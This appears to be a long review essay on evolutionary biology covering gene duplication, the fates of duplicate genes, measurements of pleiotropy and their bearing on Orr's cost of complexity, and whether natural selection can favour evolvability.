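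## Gene duplication as a way to add parts safely

A mutation that damages a gene is more likely to be harmless if the organism has a spare copy. Mistakes in copying DNA sometimes produce spare copies, and the geneticist Susumu Ohno argued in his 1970 book *Evolution by Gene Duplication* that these copies are the main source of new genes. One copy keeps doing the old job, while the other can accumulate what he called "formerly forbidden mutations" and may eventually do something new. If Ohno was right, organisms can become more complex, in the sense of having more genes, without putting their existing functions at risk.

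A spare copy should help most when a gene faces conflicting demands. Tomanek (2024), in *Shining a light on Ohno's dilemma*, describes an adaptive conflict in which a gene that changes to carry out a new task gets worse at its original one. Selection on a single copy can only produce a compromise between the two tasks, but duplication allows each copy to specialise in one of them.

### Four fates of a spare copy

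Specialisation is only one of the possible outcomes. Mihajlovic, Iyengar and colleagues (2025), in *A direct experimental test of Ohno's hypothesis*, list four:

- Loss. Harmful mutations disable one copy, or a deletion removes it.
- New function. One copy acquires a useful new role and the other keeps the old one.
- Division of the old functions. Each copy loses some of the original gene's functions, so the organism needs both.
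- Retention for dosage. Both copies keep the same function because the organism benefits from making more of the product.

### How harmful mutations can preserve both copies

In Ohno's account, only a helpful mutation can save a spare copy from eventual loss. *Preservation of Duplicate Genes by Complementary, Degenerative Mutations* (Force, Lynch and colleagues, 1999) showed that harmful mutations can also preserve one. Many genes have several control regions, stretches of DNA that each switch the gene on in a particular tissue or at a particular stage of development. Damage to one region removes only part of the gene's function.

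One example is the gene *En1*. In mice and chickens, it is active both in the buds that grow into forelimbs and in certain neurons of the hindbrain and spinal cord. Zebrafish have two versions of the gene, left over from an ancient duplication. One is active in the fin buds and the other in the neurons.

Suppose the original gene had one control region for fins, another for neurons, and a coding sequence that specifies the protein, and that mutations disable each of the three equally often. Just after the duplication, disabling any one of these parts does no harm, because the other copy still has a working version. The damaged copy can therefore spread through the population by drift.

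The first mutation to spread has a one-in-three chance of being in a coding sequence, which leaves that copy useless. Otherwise it disables a control region, say the fin region of copy 1. The fish then needs copy 2 for its fins, so selection removes any mutation that disables copy 2's fin region or coding sequence. The fish can still lose copy 1's coding sequence, copy 1's neuron region or copy 2's neuron region without harm. Either of the first two losses leaves copy 1 with no function. But if copy 2 loses its neuron region, the fish needs copy 1 for its neurons and copy 2 for its fins, so selection preserves both copies. The chance of this outcome is 2/3 × 1/3, or 22%.

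None of these mutations was helpful, and neither gene does anything new. But each gene is less pleiotropic than the original, because a change to its protein affects only fins or only neurons instead of both. Each protein can therefore adapt to its own tissue.

For a gene with two control regions, the chance that both copies survive is 2r²/(1 + 2r)², where r is the rate of disabling mutations in one control region divided by the rate in the coding sequence. The table compares this with the chance for a gene with five control regions.

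| r | Two control regions | Five control regions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 9% |
| 0.3 | 7% | 30% |
| 1 | 22% | 61% |

The process can therefore preserve a large share of duplicates only if genes have many control regions, or regions that mutations easily disable. Force and colleagues thought such genes were common in animals and plants, but they had no direct measurements of r.

They did have evidence that duplicates survive more often than Ohno's account predicts. About half the duplicate genes of the clawed frog *Xenopus laevis* have survived the 30 million years since its genome doubled, and 72% of those in maize have survived for 11 million. Their model also predicts that survival should fall with each further doubling, because genes that have already divided their functions have fewer left to divide. Among the *Hox* genes, which help to set the identity of regions along the body,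 79% of pairs survived after the first doubling in early vertebrates, 64% after the second in the lineage leading to mice, and 29% after a third in the lineage leading to zebrafish. Age can't explain the trend, since the latest duplicates have had the least time to disappear.

Some gene families divide their functions less readily. According to *Heterogeneous Conservation of Dlx Paralog Co-Expression in Jawed Vertebrates*, most copies of the *Dlx* genes are still active in many of the same places after hundreds of millions of years. This is probably because neighbouring copies share control regions and the genes are highly pleiotropic. If one stretch of DNA controls several functions, a mutation can't easily remove just one of them.

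### Most copies decay first

Mutations that disable a gene are far more common than mutations that give it a useful new function, so a spare copy will usually decay before it becomes useful. Biologists call this problem Ohno's dilemma.

In *The evolutionary fate and consequences of duplicate genes*, Lynch and Conery (2000) used the genomes of several animals, plants and fungi to estimate how quickly duplicate genes arise and are lost. Duplicates arose at an average rate of 0.01 per gene per million years, and mutations silenced the vast majority within a few million years. In later work, they put the average half-life at about four million years. At these rates, a genome of 20,000 genes gains about 200 duplicates every million years, and about 3% of those still work after 20 million years.

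Lynch and Conery's estimate of the duplication rate is probably too high. They judged the age of a duplicate pair by how much its two sequences differed, but one copy sometimes overwrites part of the other, which makes an old pair look young. *Duplication and Gene Conversion in the Drosophila melanogaster Genome* avoids this error by comparing species. In the roughly 2.3 million years since one fruit fly species split from a close relative, 31 of its roughly 13,000 single-copy genes have duplicated, a rate of 0.001 per gene per million years.

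Even at the lower rate, a genome of 20,000 genes would produce about 2,000 duplicates in 100 million years. If 1% of them acquired new functions, the lineage would gain 20 new genes. Duplication could therefore be an important source of new genes over long periods, even though Ohno's dilemma makes it inefficient.

### New functions that start before the duplication

The dilemma arises because Ohno's spare copy is useless until it gains a helpful mutation. In the newer innovation-amplification-divergence model, the new function exists before duplication, as a weak side activity of the original gene's protein. When a change in the environment makes this activity valuable, extra copies of the gene help immediately because they make more of the protein.

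If a gene's side activity supplies 5% of what a cell needs, ten copies of the gene supply 50%, and each copy is another place where a mutation could improve the activity. Once one copy does the new job well, selection stops maintaining the surplus copies and the cell can lose them, keeping one gene for the original job and one for the new one.

Joakim Näsvall, Dan Andersson and colleagues observed this process in *Salmonella* bacteria. The bacteria lacked a gene needed to make the amino acid tryptophan, but a modified version of another gene, *hisA*, produced an enzyme that could weakly carry out both the missing step and its usual step in making histidine. The researchers grew the bacteria without either amino acid. According to Uppsala University's *Evolution of new genes in the laboratory in real time* (2012), the bacteria evolved up to 20 copies of the gene. Mutations then made some copies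 better at one task, some at the other, and some at both. This took a few thousand generations, or about a year.

The experimenters had chosen favourable conditions, including a gene that had both activities and lay in a part of the genome where duplications are common. *Experimental evolution reveals bifunctional genetic solutions to loss of trpF in Salmonella* (Näsvall and Abdalaal, 2026) describes an experiment that started instead with ordinary genes in their usual places. The researchers gave 56 populations a little tryptophan, which ran out during each cycle of growth. Within 85 to 430 generations, 34 populations had evolved to grow without it. The researchers sequenced the whole genomes of 21 of these and found extra copies of the gene responsible in only one population, which had about eight copies that showed no sign of specialising.

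Most of the other populations had mutations in a single copy of *hisA* or of another gene, *trpA*. The *hisA* mutants all grew more slowly when tryptophan was available, but six of the ten *trpA* mutants tested did their original job as well as before. This fits the argument in *Mutational Pathways and Trade-Offs Between HisA and TrpF Functions* (Lundin, Näsvall and Andersson, 2020) that duplication helps when two functions conflict strongly, while a single gene can do both jobs if the conflict is weak. The intermittent supply of tryptophan may also have selected against extra copies, which burden the cell even when it doesn't need them.

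Duplicates that a genome already has may matter more than new ones. In *The Genomic Basis of Evolutionary Innovation in Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, Toll-Riera, San Millan and colleagues (2016) grew 380 populations of the bacterium on 95 carbon sources. Mutations in existing duplicates were common when the bacteria had to evolve a new metabolic ability, but not when they only had to improve one they already had.

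### Testing Ohno's hypothesis directly

The number of gene copies could change in the *Salmonella* experiments, so those experiments can't separate the benefit of a spare copy from the benefit of making more protein. Mihajlovic and colleagues kept the number fixed. They gave *Escherichia coli* a small ring of DNA with two copies of a gene for a protein that glows both green and blue. Control bacteria carried the same ring with one copy disabled.

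Each experiment had five rounds. In each round, the researchers introduced about two amino-acid changes per gene and then selected cells by their glow, keeping only the top 0.01% in the last three rounds. They selected for green, blue, both colours, green without blue, or blue without green, and also ran experiments without selection. They repeated each of these six treatments three times for each kind of bacteria, making 36 experiments in total.

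The first part of Ohno's argument held up. In the experiments that selected for green, the first round of mutations stopped 74% of single-copy variants from glowing, but only 59% of double-copy variants. If each copy fails independently, the expected figure for two copies is 0.74², or 55%. Genes in double-copy populations also accumulated more mutations at first, averaging 0.83 per gene after one round, compared with 0.46 in single-copy populations. Some combinations of helpful mutations appeared earlier in the double-copy populations.

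However, the double-copy populations did not evolve faster. They were always brighter, but only because they had started brighter, and their green glow increased by no greater a percentage than that of the single-copy populations. After one round, 38% of the double-copy cells had a disabled copy, rising to 81% after four. Even when the researchers selected for both colours, they found no cells in which one copy had specialised in green and the other in blue.

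The test may have been unfavorable to Ohno's hypothesis, because a single amino-acid change was enough to make the protein much greener. A spare copy should matter more when a new function needs several mutations, especially if some of them are harmful on their own. Mihajlovic and colleagues also fixed the number of copies, which prevented the amplification that the newer model relies on. Their results are therefore evidence that redundancy alone is not enough to explain new functions, but not evidence against duplication in general.

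### Doubling a whole genome

Duplication can also copy every gene at once. Tong, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Genome duplication in a long-term multicellularity evolution experiment*, studied snowflake yeast, whose cells stay attached after dividing and form clusters. Every day for 1,000 days (about 5,000 generations), the researchers selected the clusters that sank fastest, which favoured large ones. By day 50, cells with four sets of chromosomes instead of the usual two had come to dominate all ten populations, and they remained dominant.

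Doubling the genome helped immediately because it made the cells larger and longer, which made the clusters larger. When the researchers engineered yeast with four sets of chromosomes and mixed it with ordinary snowflake yeast, the engineered yeast's share rose from 53% to 82% in three days of selection for fast sinking. The advantage depended on the environment. After 70 days of selection for small clusters, 22 of 40 populations founded by yeast from day 1,000 had lost chromosomes.

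The doubled genome also made later changes possible. By day 600, five populations that lacked working mitochondria had evolved clusters about 20,000 times their original size and had gained or lost copies of individual chromosomes. To test whether these chromosome changes affected cluster size, Tong and colleagues isolated 25 strains that had spontaneously lost the ability to form such large clusters. In 24 of them, the number of copies of at least one chromosome had changed. In 20 cases, the affected chromosome had also changed in number when large clusters first evolved, and each time the new change reversed the earlier one.

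These benefits came from having more or fewer copies of existing genes, so they don't show that duplicates acquired new functions. The division of functions in Force and colleagues' model typically takes millions of years, far longer than the experiment lasted. But the experiment shows that an immediate benefit can maintain a doubled genome in yeast for thousands of generations, which gives its genes more time to diverge.

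Doubling the whole genome can also slow adaptation. In *Adaptive genome duplication affects patterns of molecular evolution in Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, Fisher, Buskirk and colleagues (2018) followed 46 yeast populations that began with one set of chromosomes and doubled it during 4,000 generations. The doubling raised fitness immediately, but the populations adapted more slowly afterwards. A likely reason is that the second copy of a gene can hide the effects of helpful mutations in the first, just as it hides those of harmful ones.

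### The costs of extra genes

Duplication can thus free a gene from conflicting demands, but it has risks. Many proteins work in complexes that need their parts in fixed proportions, and copying the gene for only one part upsets those proportions. Doubling the whole genome preserves them, which, according to *Duplicate and die* (2000), may help more of the copies survive. Smaller duplications often include tens or even hundreds of neighbouring genes. *Amplicon Remodeling and Genomic Mutations Drive Population Dynamics after Segmental Amplification* describes how the number of copies rises only until the harm from making the neighbours' unneeded proteins balances the benefit of the useful one.

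Extra genes also add places where a copying error can do harm, which matters if copying accuracy limits the length of the genome. In the zebrafish example, the original gene had three essential parts: a coding sequence and two control regions. Now that two copies have split its functions, the fish needs four parts, because both coding sequences are essential, even though the two genes together do only what one did before. The fish has also lost its spare, since neither gene can now replace the other.

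Copies can also come to depend on each other in other ways. *Evolution of a New Function by Degenerative Mutation in Cephalochordate Steroid Receptors* points out that the major models assume the two copies' products do not interact, but in amphioxus, a small marine relative of vertebrates, they do. One of two related hormone receptors no longer responds to the hormone, but it still attaches to the same DNA as the other receptor and so blocks that receptor. A mutation that changes how strongly either receptor attaches to DNA can now alter what the other does, so the duplication has added a gene without making the two independent.

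## How many traits do mutations really affect?

When two copies of a gene divide its functions, each becomes less pleiotropic than the original. The benefit of such changes depends on how pleiotropic genes and mutations usually are. Orr's cost of complexity is severe if every mutation affects every trait, but much smaller if most mutations affect only a few. Complexity still means the number of traits under selection, which nobody can count directly, so researchers use substitutes such as the number of cell types or the connections among genes.

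### Three ways to count

Biologists can delete a gene and record which traits change. They can also cross two strains and look for regions of the genome where a trait differs depending on which strain's version the descendants inherited. In genome-wide association studies, they look for links between DNA variants and traits across large numbers of people.

These methods can give different answers for the same gene. In *The many faces of pleiotropy*, Paaby and Rockman (2013) distinguish the number of traits a mutation changes from the number of functions a gene has. Deleting a gene removes all its functions, whereas a natural mutation may alter the gene's activity in only one tissue. Orr's argument is about mutations, so counts from deleted genes may overstate the relevant pleiotropy.

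The count also depends on how researchers list traits, since they may count closely related traits once or several times. Studies with few animals miss more of the small effects, so they will find fewer affected traits than larger studies.

### Mouse skeletons and deleted genes

Two studies convinced many biologists that pleiotropy is limited. The first, *Pleiotropic scaling of gene effects and the 'cost of complexity'* (Günter Wagner, Kenney-Hunt and colleagues, 2008), analysed 102 regions of the mouse genome that affect the skeleton. Of the 70 skeletal traits measured, a typical region affected about six, and the most pleiotropic affected 30.

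In 2010 Zhi Wang, Ben-Yang Liao and Jianzhi Zhang compared the effects of disabling genes in yeast, nematodes and mice. The median gene affected 1% to 9% of the traits, depending on the dataset. The effects were also modular, meaning that genes tended to affect the same groups of traits and few traits outside them.

Both studies also found that genes or regions affecting more traits had larger effects on each one. Orr had instead assumed that a mutation's total effect, r, stays the same as traits are added. Hwang and colleagues discuss an alternative in which the effect on each trait stays the same, so r grows with the square root of the number of traits. In the mouse data, r grew even faster, roughly in proportion to the number of traits.

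The table applies Orr's formula to these three possibilities. In all three, every mutation affects all of an organism's traits, and with ten traits it moves the organism 5% of the distance to the optimum. The figures are speeds of adaptation relative to an organism with ten traits.

| Traits | Same total effect | Same effect per trait | Total effect proportional to number of traits |
|---|---|---|---|
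| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 30 | 0.30 | 0.77 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.03 |

In the last column, adaptation is fastest at an intermediate number of traits. Fewer mutations help with 30 traits than with ten (34% versus 47%), but the helpful ones bring larger gains and are more likely to survive drift. With 100 traits, a mutation moves the organism in a nearly random direction by half its distance from the optimum, and only 0.6% help. Wang and colleagues concluded that organisms of intermediate complexity adapt fastest. Jones adds in *On the origin of complexity* that pleiotropy may even have promoted the evolution of complex forms.

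This conclusion does not follow directly from the measurements, which compare genes within a species, while Orr compared whole organisms. A gene that affects 30 of a mouse's traits may not resemble a typical gene in an organism that has only 30 traits. In a later version of Fisher's model, in which mutations are modular, adaptation is fastest when each mutation affects an intermediate number of traits, but it still slows steadily as the organism's total number of traits grows.

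### What small effects can hide

The first objection, raised by Hermisson and McGregor (2008) in *Pleiotropic scaling and QTL data*, was that the mouse regions were large enough to contain many genes, so some probably held more than one mutation. Suppose a region has two mutations that each change 20 traits by one unit, including 12 traits that both change in the same direction. The region then affects 28 traits with a total effect of 8 units. A single mutation that changed 28 traits by one unit would have a total effect of only 5.3, so treating the region as one mutation gives the false impression that mutations affecting more traits have larger effects on each trait.

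Wagner and his colleagues replied that this explanation would require the mutations in their four most pleiotropic regions to affect about 19 traits each, which was unlikely given the rest of their data. But they accepted that a constant effect per trait was a reasonable assumption for now. In the table, that assumption removes the advantage of intermediate complexity, though the cost is still milder than Orr's. The objection does not apply to Wang and colleagues, who studied the effects of disabling one gene at a time.

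Hill and Zhang (2012; Xu-Sheng Zhang, not Wang's co-author) raised a broader objection in *On the pleiotropic structure of the genotype-phenotype map*. They analysed models in which every gene affects every trait, but by varying amounts. After they discarded effects too small to be statistically significant, the models gave results similar to the experimental ones, including the apparent modularity.

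For example, suppose two genes each affect all 100 measured traits, and their effects follow bell curves centred on zero, with a standard deviation of one unit for the first gene and two for the second. If researchers can detect only effects larger than two units, they will find about five traits for the first gene and 32 for the second. The detected effects will average 2.4 units for the first gene and 3.1 for the second. Pleiotropy will seem limited, and the gene that seems to affect more traits will also seem to have larger effects on each one, although both genes affect all 100 traits.

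Günter Wagner and Jianzhi Zhang replied in 2012 that biologists have no good reason to assume universal pleiotropy by default. That is a fair point about the burden of proof, but it doesn't show that the undetected effects don't exist.

Whether those effects matter depends on their size. If a mutation changes one trait by a full unit and 99 others by a hundredth of a unit each, its total effect is only 0.5% larger than if it changed the one trait alone. In Fisher's model it behaves almost exactly like a mutation that affects a single trait. But in the example with two genes, the first gene's 95 or so undetected effects account for 74% of its squared total effect, and they would slow adaptation considerably. We can't distinguish these cases by counting the traits that pass a statistical test, so the count is weak evidence about the cost of complexity.

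### Related traits and changing counts

Better measurements have also helped researchers decide which traits are separate. In *Extent and context dependence of pleiotropy revealed by high-throughput single-cell phenotyping*, Geiler-Samerotte, Li and colleagues (2020) studied the offspring of two wild yeast strains, one from soil near an oak tree and the other from a wine barrel. They measured 167 features of cell shape in about 800 cells from each of 374 offspring strains. They found 41 regions of the genome that affected at least one feature, and 36 of these affected several. The median was five features, but one region affected 73.

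The researchers then looked at genetically identical cells. If two features vary together among such cells, as circumference and area must, a mutation that changes one will usually change the other. They call this vertical pleiotropy. In horizontal pleiotropy, a mutation links features that otherwise vary independently. Both kinds were common. The links between features also changed with drug treatment, the stage of cell division and the rest of the genotype, so a mutation that affects few features in one setting may affect others in a different setting.

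A later experiment found that much pleiotropy is specific to one strain. *Most Pleiotropic Effects of Gene Knockouts Are Evolutionarily Transient in Yeasts* (2024) reports the effects of deleting the same 100 regulatory genes in two strains of one yeast species. About 85% of the effects on the activity of other genes differed between the strains. The shared effects tended to involve genes with functions related to the deleted gene's. In offspring of the two strains, newly evolved variants altered the activity of more genes than old ones did, possibly because selection removes variants with many side effects. This result is compatible with Martin and Tate's finding that older genes are more pleiotropic, because an old gene can carry new variants.

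In humans, the number of traits a mutation appears to affect depends heavily on the kind of evidence. Barbitoff, Bogaichuk and colleagues compared four sources of data in *Functional Determinants and Evolutionary Consequences of Pleiotropy in Complex and Mendelian Traits* (2025). They counted broad categories of abnormality for rare diseases and mouse mutants, and groups of correlated traits for the two large genetic surveys.

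| Evidence | Genes with any known effect | Median number of effects | Genes with only one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare human diseases | 4,999 | 11 | 6% |
| Mouse mutants | 12,834 | 4 | 13% |
| UK Biobank survey | 6,469 | 1 | 60% |
| FinnGen survey (Finland) | 5,650 | 2 | 41% |

Most of the data on rare diseases and mice come from mutations that disable a gene, while the surveys mainly detect common variants that slightly change a gene's activity. The more severe mutations probably have more effects, but the difference also reflects how doctors and researchers describe and group traits. Trait counts for the human and mouse versions of a gene had a correlation of only 0.26. Counts from rare human diseases had no significant correlation with those from either survey. It makes little sense to ask how pleiotropic a gene is without specifying the mutation and the list of traits.

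### How many traits matter at once

Orr's cost of complexity depends on traits that affect fitness, so another approach is to ignore the traits and study fitness alone. *Low-dimensional genotype-fitness mapping across divergent environments suggests a limiting functions model* (Ghosh, Kinsler and colleagues, 2025) did this with yeast mutants that had adapted to scarce glucose. Each strain carried a DNA barcode, so the researchers could let thousands compete in one flask and track the share of each.

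The researchers measured fitness in three main environments. The mutants had evolved in two of these, one where the yeast were moved to fresh food every day and one where they were moved every two days. The third had added salt. In each environment, the researchers made about 20 small changes, such as raising the temperature by two degrees or adding a low dose of a drug. If all the mutants had improved in the same way, they would respond alike to these changes, and a single dimension would explain the results. The more ways the mutants differ, the more dimensions are needed.

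Ghosh and colleagues tested two explanations for why adaptive mutations might appear to affect few traits. One is that selection favors mutations with few side effects in the environment where they arise. If so, moving the mutants to other environments should reveal many hidden side effects and increase the number of dimensions. The other is that mutations always have many effects, but only a few functions limit fitness in any one environment. If so, the number of dimensions should stay low in every environment, but the dimensions should differ between environments.

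The results favour the second explanation. For one set of mutants that had evolved with two-day transfers, the researchers detected four dimensions under two-day transfers and three in each of the other environments. The dimensions overlapped only partly. One dimension that mattered little with daily transfers explained nearly 20% of the variation in fitness in the salty environment.

If this holds generally, even a very complex organism could have only a few traits under strong selection at a time, and Orr's cost of complexity would be small. But the side effects would remain and could become harmful when conditions change. The evidence comes from one single-celled species in three similar laboratory environments. The mutants studied also had unusually large benefits, and most had either a doubled genome or altered signalling genes.

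### Harmful mutations across species and genes

Researchers can also test Fisher's model with harmful mutations, which are easier to study than helpful ones because they are far more common. For a given effect per trait, the model predicts that mutations in more complex organisms do more harm on average and that the harm varies less from one mutation to the next. Selection keeps harmful variants rare, so researchers can estimate the harm by comparing how common different variants are in a population.

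In *The distribution of fitness effects of nonsynonymous mutations varies phylogenetically across animals*, Lin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) estimated how mutations that change a protein affect fitness in 11 species and subspecies. In mammals, 22–47% of these mutations lowered fitness by at least 1%, compared with 0–5.4% in insects and birds. To check whether the method misses severe mutations in large populations, they simulated fruit flies with mutations as harmful as those in humans, and the method recovered the correct average effect.

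Lin and colleagues consider mammals more complex than insects because they have more cell types, larger genomes and more extensive networks of interacting proteins. If so, the average harm of mutations in the two groups fits Fisher's model. But mammals also tend to have smaller populations, which drift further from their optimum, and the model predicts more severely harmful mutations in such populations too. Population size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because house mice have a larger estimated long-term population than collared flycatchers (about 208,000 compared with 138,000), yet mouse mutations are on average nearly five times as harmful.

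The variation in harm suggests instead that mutations affect fewer traits in mammals. Applied to Lin and colleagues' estimates, Martin and Lenormand's formula for the effective number of traits gives 0.2–0.4 for the mammals and 0.4–0.7 for the insects and birds. When Lin and colleagues fitted a fuller version of Fisher's model, the number of traits affected per mutation was again generally lower in mammals, at 0.17–0.60 compared with 0.49–4.5 in the others. In that model, mutations did more harm in mammals because they had larger effects on each trait. The estimates of trait number and effect size were strongly correlated, so the data may not separate them well. Even so, the study is evidence that mutations do more harm in mammals, but not that they affect more traits.

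The second study, *Gene-level complexity explains genome-wide variation in the distribution of fitness effects*, by Burçin Yıldırım and Jennifer James, compared mice, fruit flies and yeast, as well as genes within each species, sorted by how strongly selection acts against changes to them. Genes under stronger selection tended to be more active and to have more connections to other genes, both common signs of pleiotropy. Mutations in these genes did more harm, and the harm varied less, as Fisher's model predicts for greater complexity. The lower variation is more informative than the greater harm, which is partly circular because Yıldırım and James had sorted the genes by estimated harm.

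The pattern was less clear across whole species. After adjusting for population size, Yıldırım and James found that average harm was highest in fruit flies, not mice, and also varied most there. Lin and colleagues' estimates imply that harm was both greater and more variable in mice, with the average about five times as high as in fruit flies after the same adjustment. The two studies used different statistical methods, and only Yıldırım and James allowed for helpful mutations in their main estimates of harm. Until researchers resolve the conflict, neither ranking is reliable evidence about the effects of complexity.

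The studies also differ in how they measure an organism's complexity. Lin and colleagues rely on familiar differences between groups of animals. Yıldırım and James found that complexity measured gene by gene explained the effects of mutations better than such groupings did. They suggest defining an organism's complexity by the share of its genes under strong selection, which was higher in mice than in yeast. A weakness of this measure is that the strength of selection on a gene depends on many things besides the number of traits the gene affects.

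### Which genes adaptation uses

Yıldırım and James also estimated how often helpful mutations had spread relative to neutral ones. This rate was higher in yeast than in mice and fruit flies, as Orr would predict. Within each species, however, it was highest for genes under intermediate selection when the researchers divided the genes into 10 or 15 groups. The pattern was less consistent with only four groups.

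Studies of parallel adaptation, in which separate populations adapt to similar conditions, also suggest that moderate pleiotropy can help. Sticklebacks, small fish that have colonised many lakes and streams since the last ice age, are one example. Rennison and Peichel (2022), in *Pleiotropy facilitates parallel adaptation in sticklebacks*, compared 19 pairs of populations from contrasting habitats. Regions of the genome that had diverged in several pairs affected more traits on average than other regions and contained more highly connected genes, although Rennison and Peichel had expected them to be less pleiotropic. But the genes with the highest predicted pleiotropy tended to lie in other regions, so pleiotropy may hinder adaptation only at high levels.

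An experiment on fruit flies gave a similar result. Lai, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Pleiotropy increases parallel selection signatures during adaptation from standing genetic variation*, kept ten populations in hot conditions for more than 100 generations. They found 1,775 genes whose activity had changed in the same direction in at least three populations. Among these, the more pleiotropic genes changed more consistently across populations. The researchers estimated pleiotropy from how many tissues a gene is active in and how many connections it has.

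Their analysis supports two causes. Pleiotropic genes varied less in activity in the original population, which made the ten populations more likely to respond in the same way. Pleiotropy also had a direct effect, probably because one change can improve several traits at once. Fisher's model allows for such changes, but they become rare as traits are added because its mutations point in random directions. If development tends to alter traits in useful combinations, the model overstates how much added traits hinder adaptation.

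Neither study measured whether pleiotropy speeds up adaptation. Populations may reuse a gene because it offers the best available mutations, even if less pleiotropic mutations would let them adapt faster. The fly experiment also relied on existing variation, whereas Orr's argument concerns new mutations.

### A direct test of Orr's prediction

A direct test would vary the number of traits under selection and keep everything else in Orr's formula the same. Researchers could grow the same yeast strain under one, two, four or eight stresses at once, such as salt, heat and a scarce nutrient. They would keep population size and mutation rate the same and adjust the strength of the stresses so that every population started equally far below its best attainable fitness. With barcoded strains, they could measure how often helpful mutations arise, how large the gains are and how fast average fitness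 rises.

They would also have to check that adding stresses adds dimensions, by making small changes to each environment, as Ghosh and colleagues did. If a few functions limit fitness no matter how many stresses there are, the experiment would not have varied complexity in Orr's sense. If the number of dimensions rises, Orr's theory predicts that adaptation will slow at least in proportion.

Yıldırım and James wrote in August 2026 that, to their knowledge, nobody had directly tested how the rate of adaptation changes with an organism's complexity. Their own comparison of yeast, flies and mice is a first step, but these organisms also differ in population size, generation time and how they reproduce, and nobody appears to have run an experiment that controls for those differences.

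## Can natural selection favour evolvability?

The number of traits that a mutation affects can evolve, and so can modularity and robustness. If selection can favour such features because they make later improvement easier, organisms can become more evolvable as they become more complex, that is, as they gain genes and interacting parts. Otherwise, the evolvability of complex organisms results from chance or from selection for other things, and it need not increase with complexity. Most of the experiments hold complexity constant and measure only evolvability.

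Evolvability can differ between lineages without changing in a consistent direction, and even a consistent change need not have happened because evolvability is useful. *E. coli* lineages in Lenski's long-term experiment, for example, live without antibiotics. *Historical contingency in the evolution of antibiotic resistance* reports that they have nonetheless come to differ in how readily they can evolve resistance, and that their earlier evolution had tended to restrict this ability. Selection can't have favoured these differences for their effect on resistance to drugs the bacteria never encountered, so the result is evidence that evolvability varies but not that selection favours it.

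### The foresight objection

The main objection is that selection acts on differences in fitness now, while the benefits of evolvability lie in an unknown future. Jeremy Draghi and Günter Wagner make this point in a 2008 paper, citing Paul Sniegowski and Helen Murphy (2006). A gene variant that will make adaptation easier in a thousand generations gives its carriers no advantage today. Drift may remove it before it becomes useful, and selection will remove it if it lowers fitness in the meantime. The eventual benefit also goes to the whole lineage, including members whose fitness the variant never lowered.

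Sex adds a further difficulty because it separates gene variants that raise the mutation rate from the good mutations they produce. Suppose a carrier of such a variant acquires a mutation that increases fitness by 10%. If the two are on different chromosomes, only half the offspring that inherit the mutation also inherit the variant. After ten generations, only about one in 1,000 copies of the mutation is still accompanied by the variant. On average, the variant gains only about 0.2 extra copies, however far the mutation spreads. Without sex, the two would spread through the whole population together.

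Michael Lynch argued in 2007 that there was no good evidence that selection had promoted features such as modularity, and that mutation and drift might explain them. A feature that generates variation need not have evolved for that purpose. Partridge and Barton (2000), in *Natural Selection*, asked whether this purpose explained a yeast prion, a modified protein that changes how fast cells grow in many environments. The prion's effect on variation does not show that it evolved to generate variation, since a fault in a cell's machinery could have a similar effect.

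Draghi and Wagner reply that the strength of the objection depends on whether past environments predict future ones, which is an empirical question. If the same problems recur, selection can favour whatever made them easier to solve before.

### Mutators in asexual bacteria

The clearest case of selection for a later benefit involves mutators, gene variants that raise the mutation rate by damaging DNA repair. Andreas Wagner (2022), in *Adaptive evolvability through direct selection instead of indirect, second‐order selection*, explains that a mutator can spread by hitchhiking. If a cell carrying a mutator acquires a helpful mutation, its descendants inherit both and may take over the population.

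Suppose one bacterium in 10,000 is a mutator with 100 times the usual mutation rate. Mutators then produce about 1% of all helpful mutations. The next successful mutation will probably arise in a non-mutator, but if the mutators' share stays the same, there is an about even chance that at least one of the next 70 will arise in a mutator. In Lenski's experiment, mutators evolved in half of the 12 populations over 60,000 generations, according to *Parallel but distinct adaptive routes in the budding and fission yeasts*.

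The advantage of mutators usually fades once a population is well adapted, because most mutations that affect fitness are then harmful and selection starts to favour a lower mutation rate. Mutators also increase the number of mutations without increasing the share that help, so they don't reduce interference between an organism's parts. A higher error rate also lowers the maximum genome length that selection can maintain, which makes mutators a poor way for organisms to become more complex.

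Another study of Lenski's bacteria found selection for evolvability that did not come from a higher mutation rate. Akst, in *Evolvability, observed*, reports on this 2011 work, in which researchers revived four strains from one population at about generation 500. Two of the strains belonged to lineages that later took over, but at that point they were less fit than the other two, whose lineages died out. When the researchers repeated the evolution many times from each strain, descendants of the eventual winners improved more. An early mutation in the losing strains had reduced the benefit of a later one, which is an example of epistasis. The winning lineages probably took over because they were more evolvable, although the difference in evolvability had arisen by chance.

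### Benefits that recombination cannot separate

From 1972 onward, the theoretical biologist Michael Conrad developed the idea that mutations smoothing the fitness landscape spread with the improvements they make possible. For example, extra amino acids might cushion a protein's structure, so that later mutations change its function only slightly and are more often beneficial. This is also a form of hitchhiking, but it could work in sexual organisms too if the smoothing mutation and the improvement are in the same gene. In humans, recombination separates two sites 1,000 bases apart only about once in 100,000 generations.

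Lee Altenberg's model of growing genomes doesn't rely on hitchhiking. In the model, each new gene affects a random set of functions, and selection keeps the gene only if it raises fitness. Suppose each function contributes between 0 and 1 to fitness and currently contributes 0.8, and that a new gene replaces the contributions of the functions it affects with random ones. A gene that affects one function then has a 20% chance of raising fitness, compared with one in 120 for a gene that affects five and about one in 3,600 for a gene that affects ten.

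In the model, if equal numbers of one-function and five-function genes arise, selection keeps 24 times as many of the first kind. Later mutations in those genes will probably have few side effects too, so the growing genome becomes easier to improve. Recombination can't interfere, because the gene that brings the immediate benefit is the same gene that will later mutate. The model depends on the assumption that a gene's effects when it first appears predict the effects of its later mutations. Evolvability in this model is a side effect of how selection filters new genes.

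In an experiment on a yellow fluorescent protein, Wagner's group found mutations that helped immediately and also later. They began with four rounds of mutation and selection. In four populations they selected strongly, keeping only the brightest 20% of yellow cells. In another four they kept any cell that glowed yellow, and in a further four they applied no selection. They then selected all 12 populations for green, keeping the top 0.01% in each of four rounds. The populations that had been under strong selection for yellow became green fastest and glowed most brightly.

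Several mutations that had become common in those populations helped the protein fold, which made it both brighter and more robust to further mutations. Wagner reports that robustness accounted for more than three-quarters of each mutation's benefit to later adaptation, and concludes that the rise in evolvability was not merely a by-product of selection for brightness. But however large that later benefit was, the mutations could have spread earlier through selection for brightness alone.

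### Flexible development as a source of evolvability

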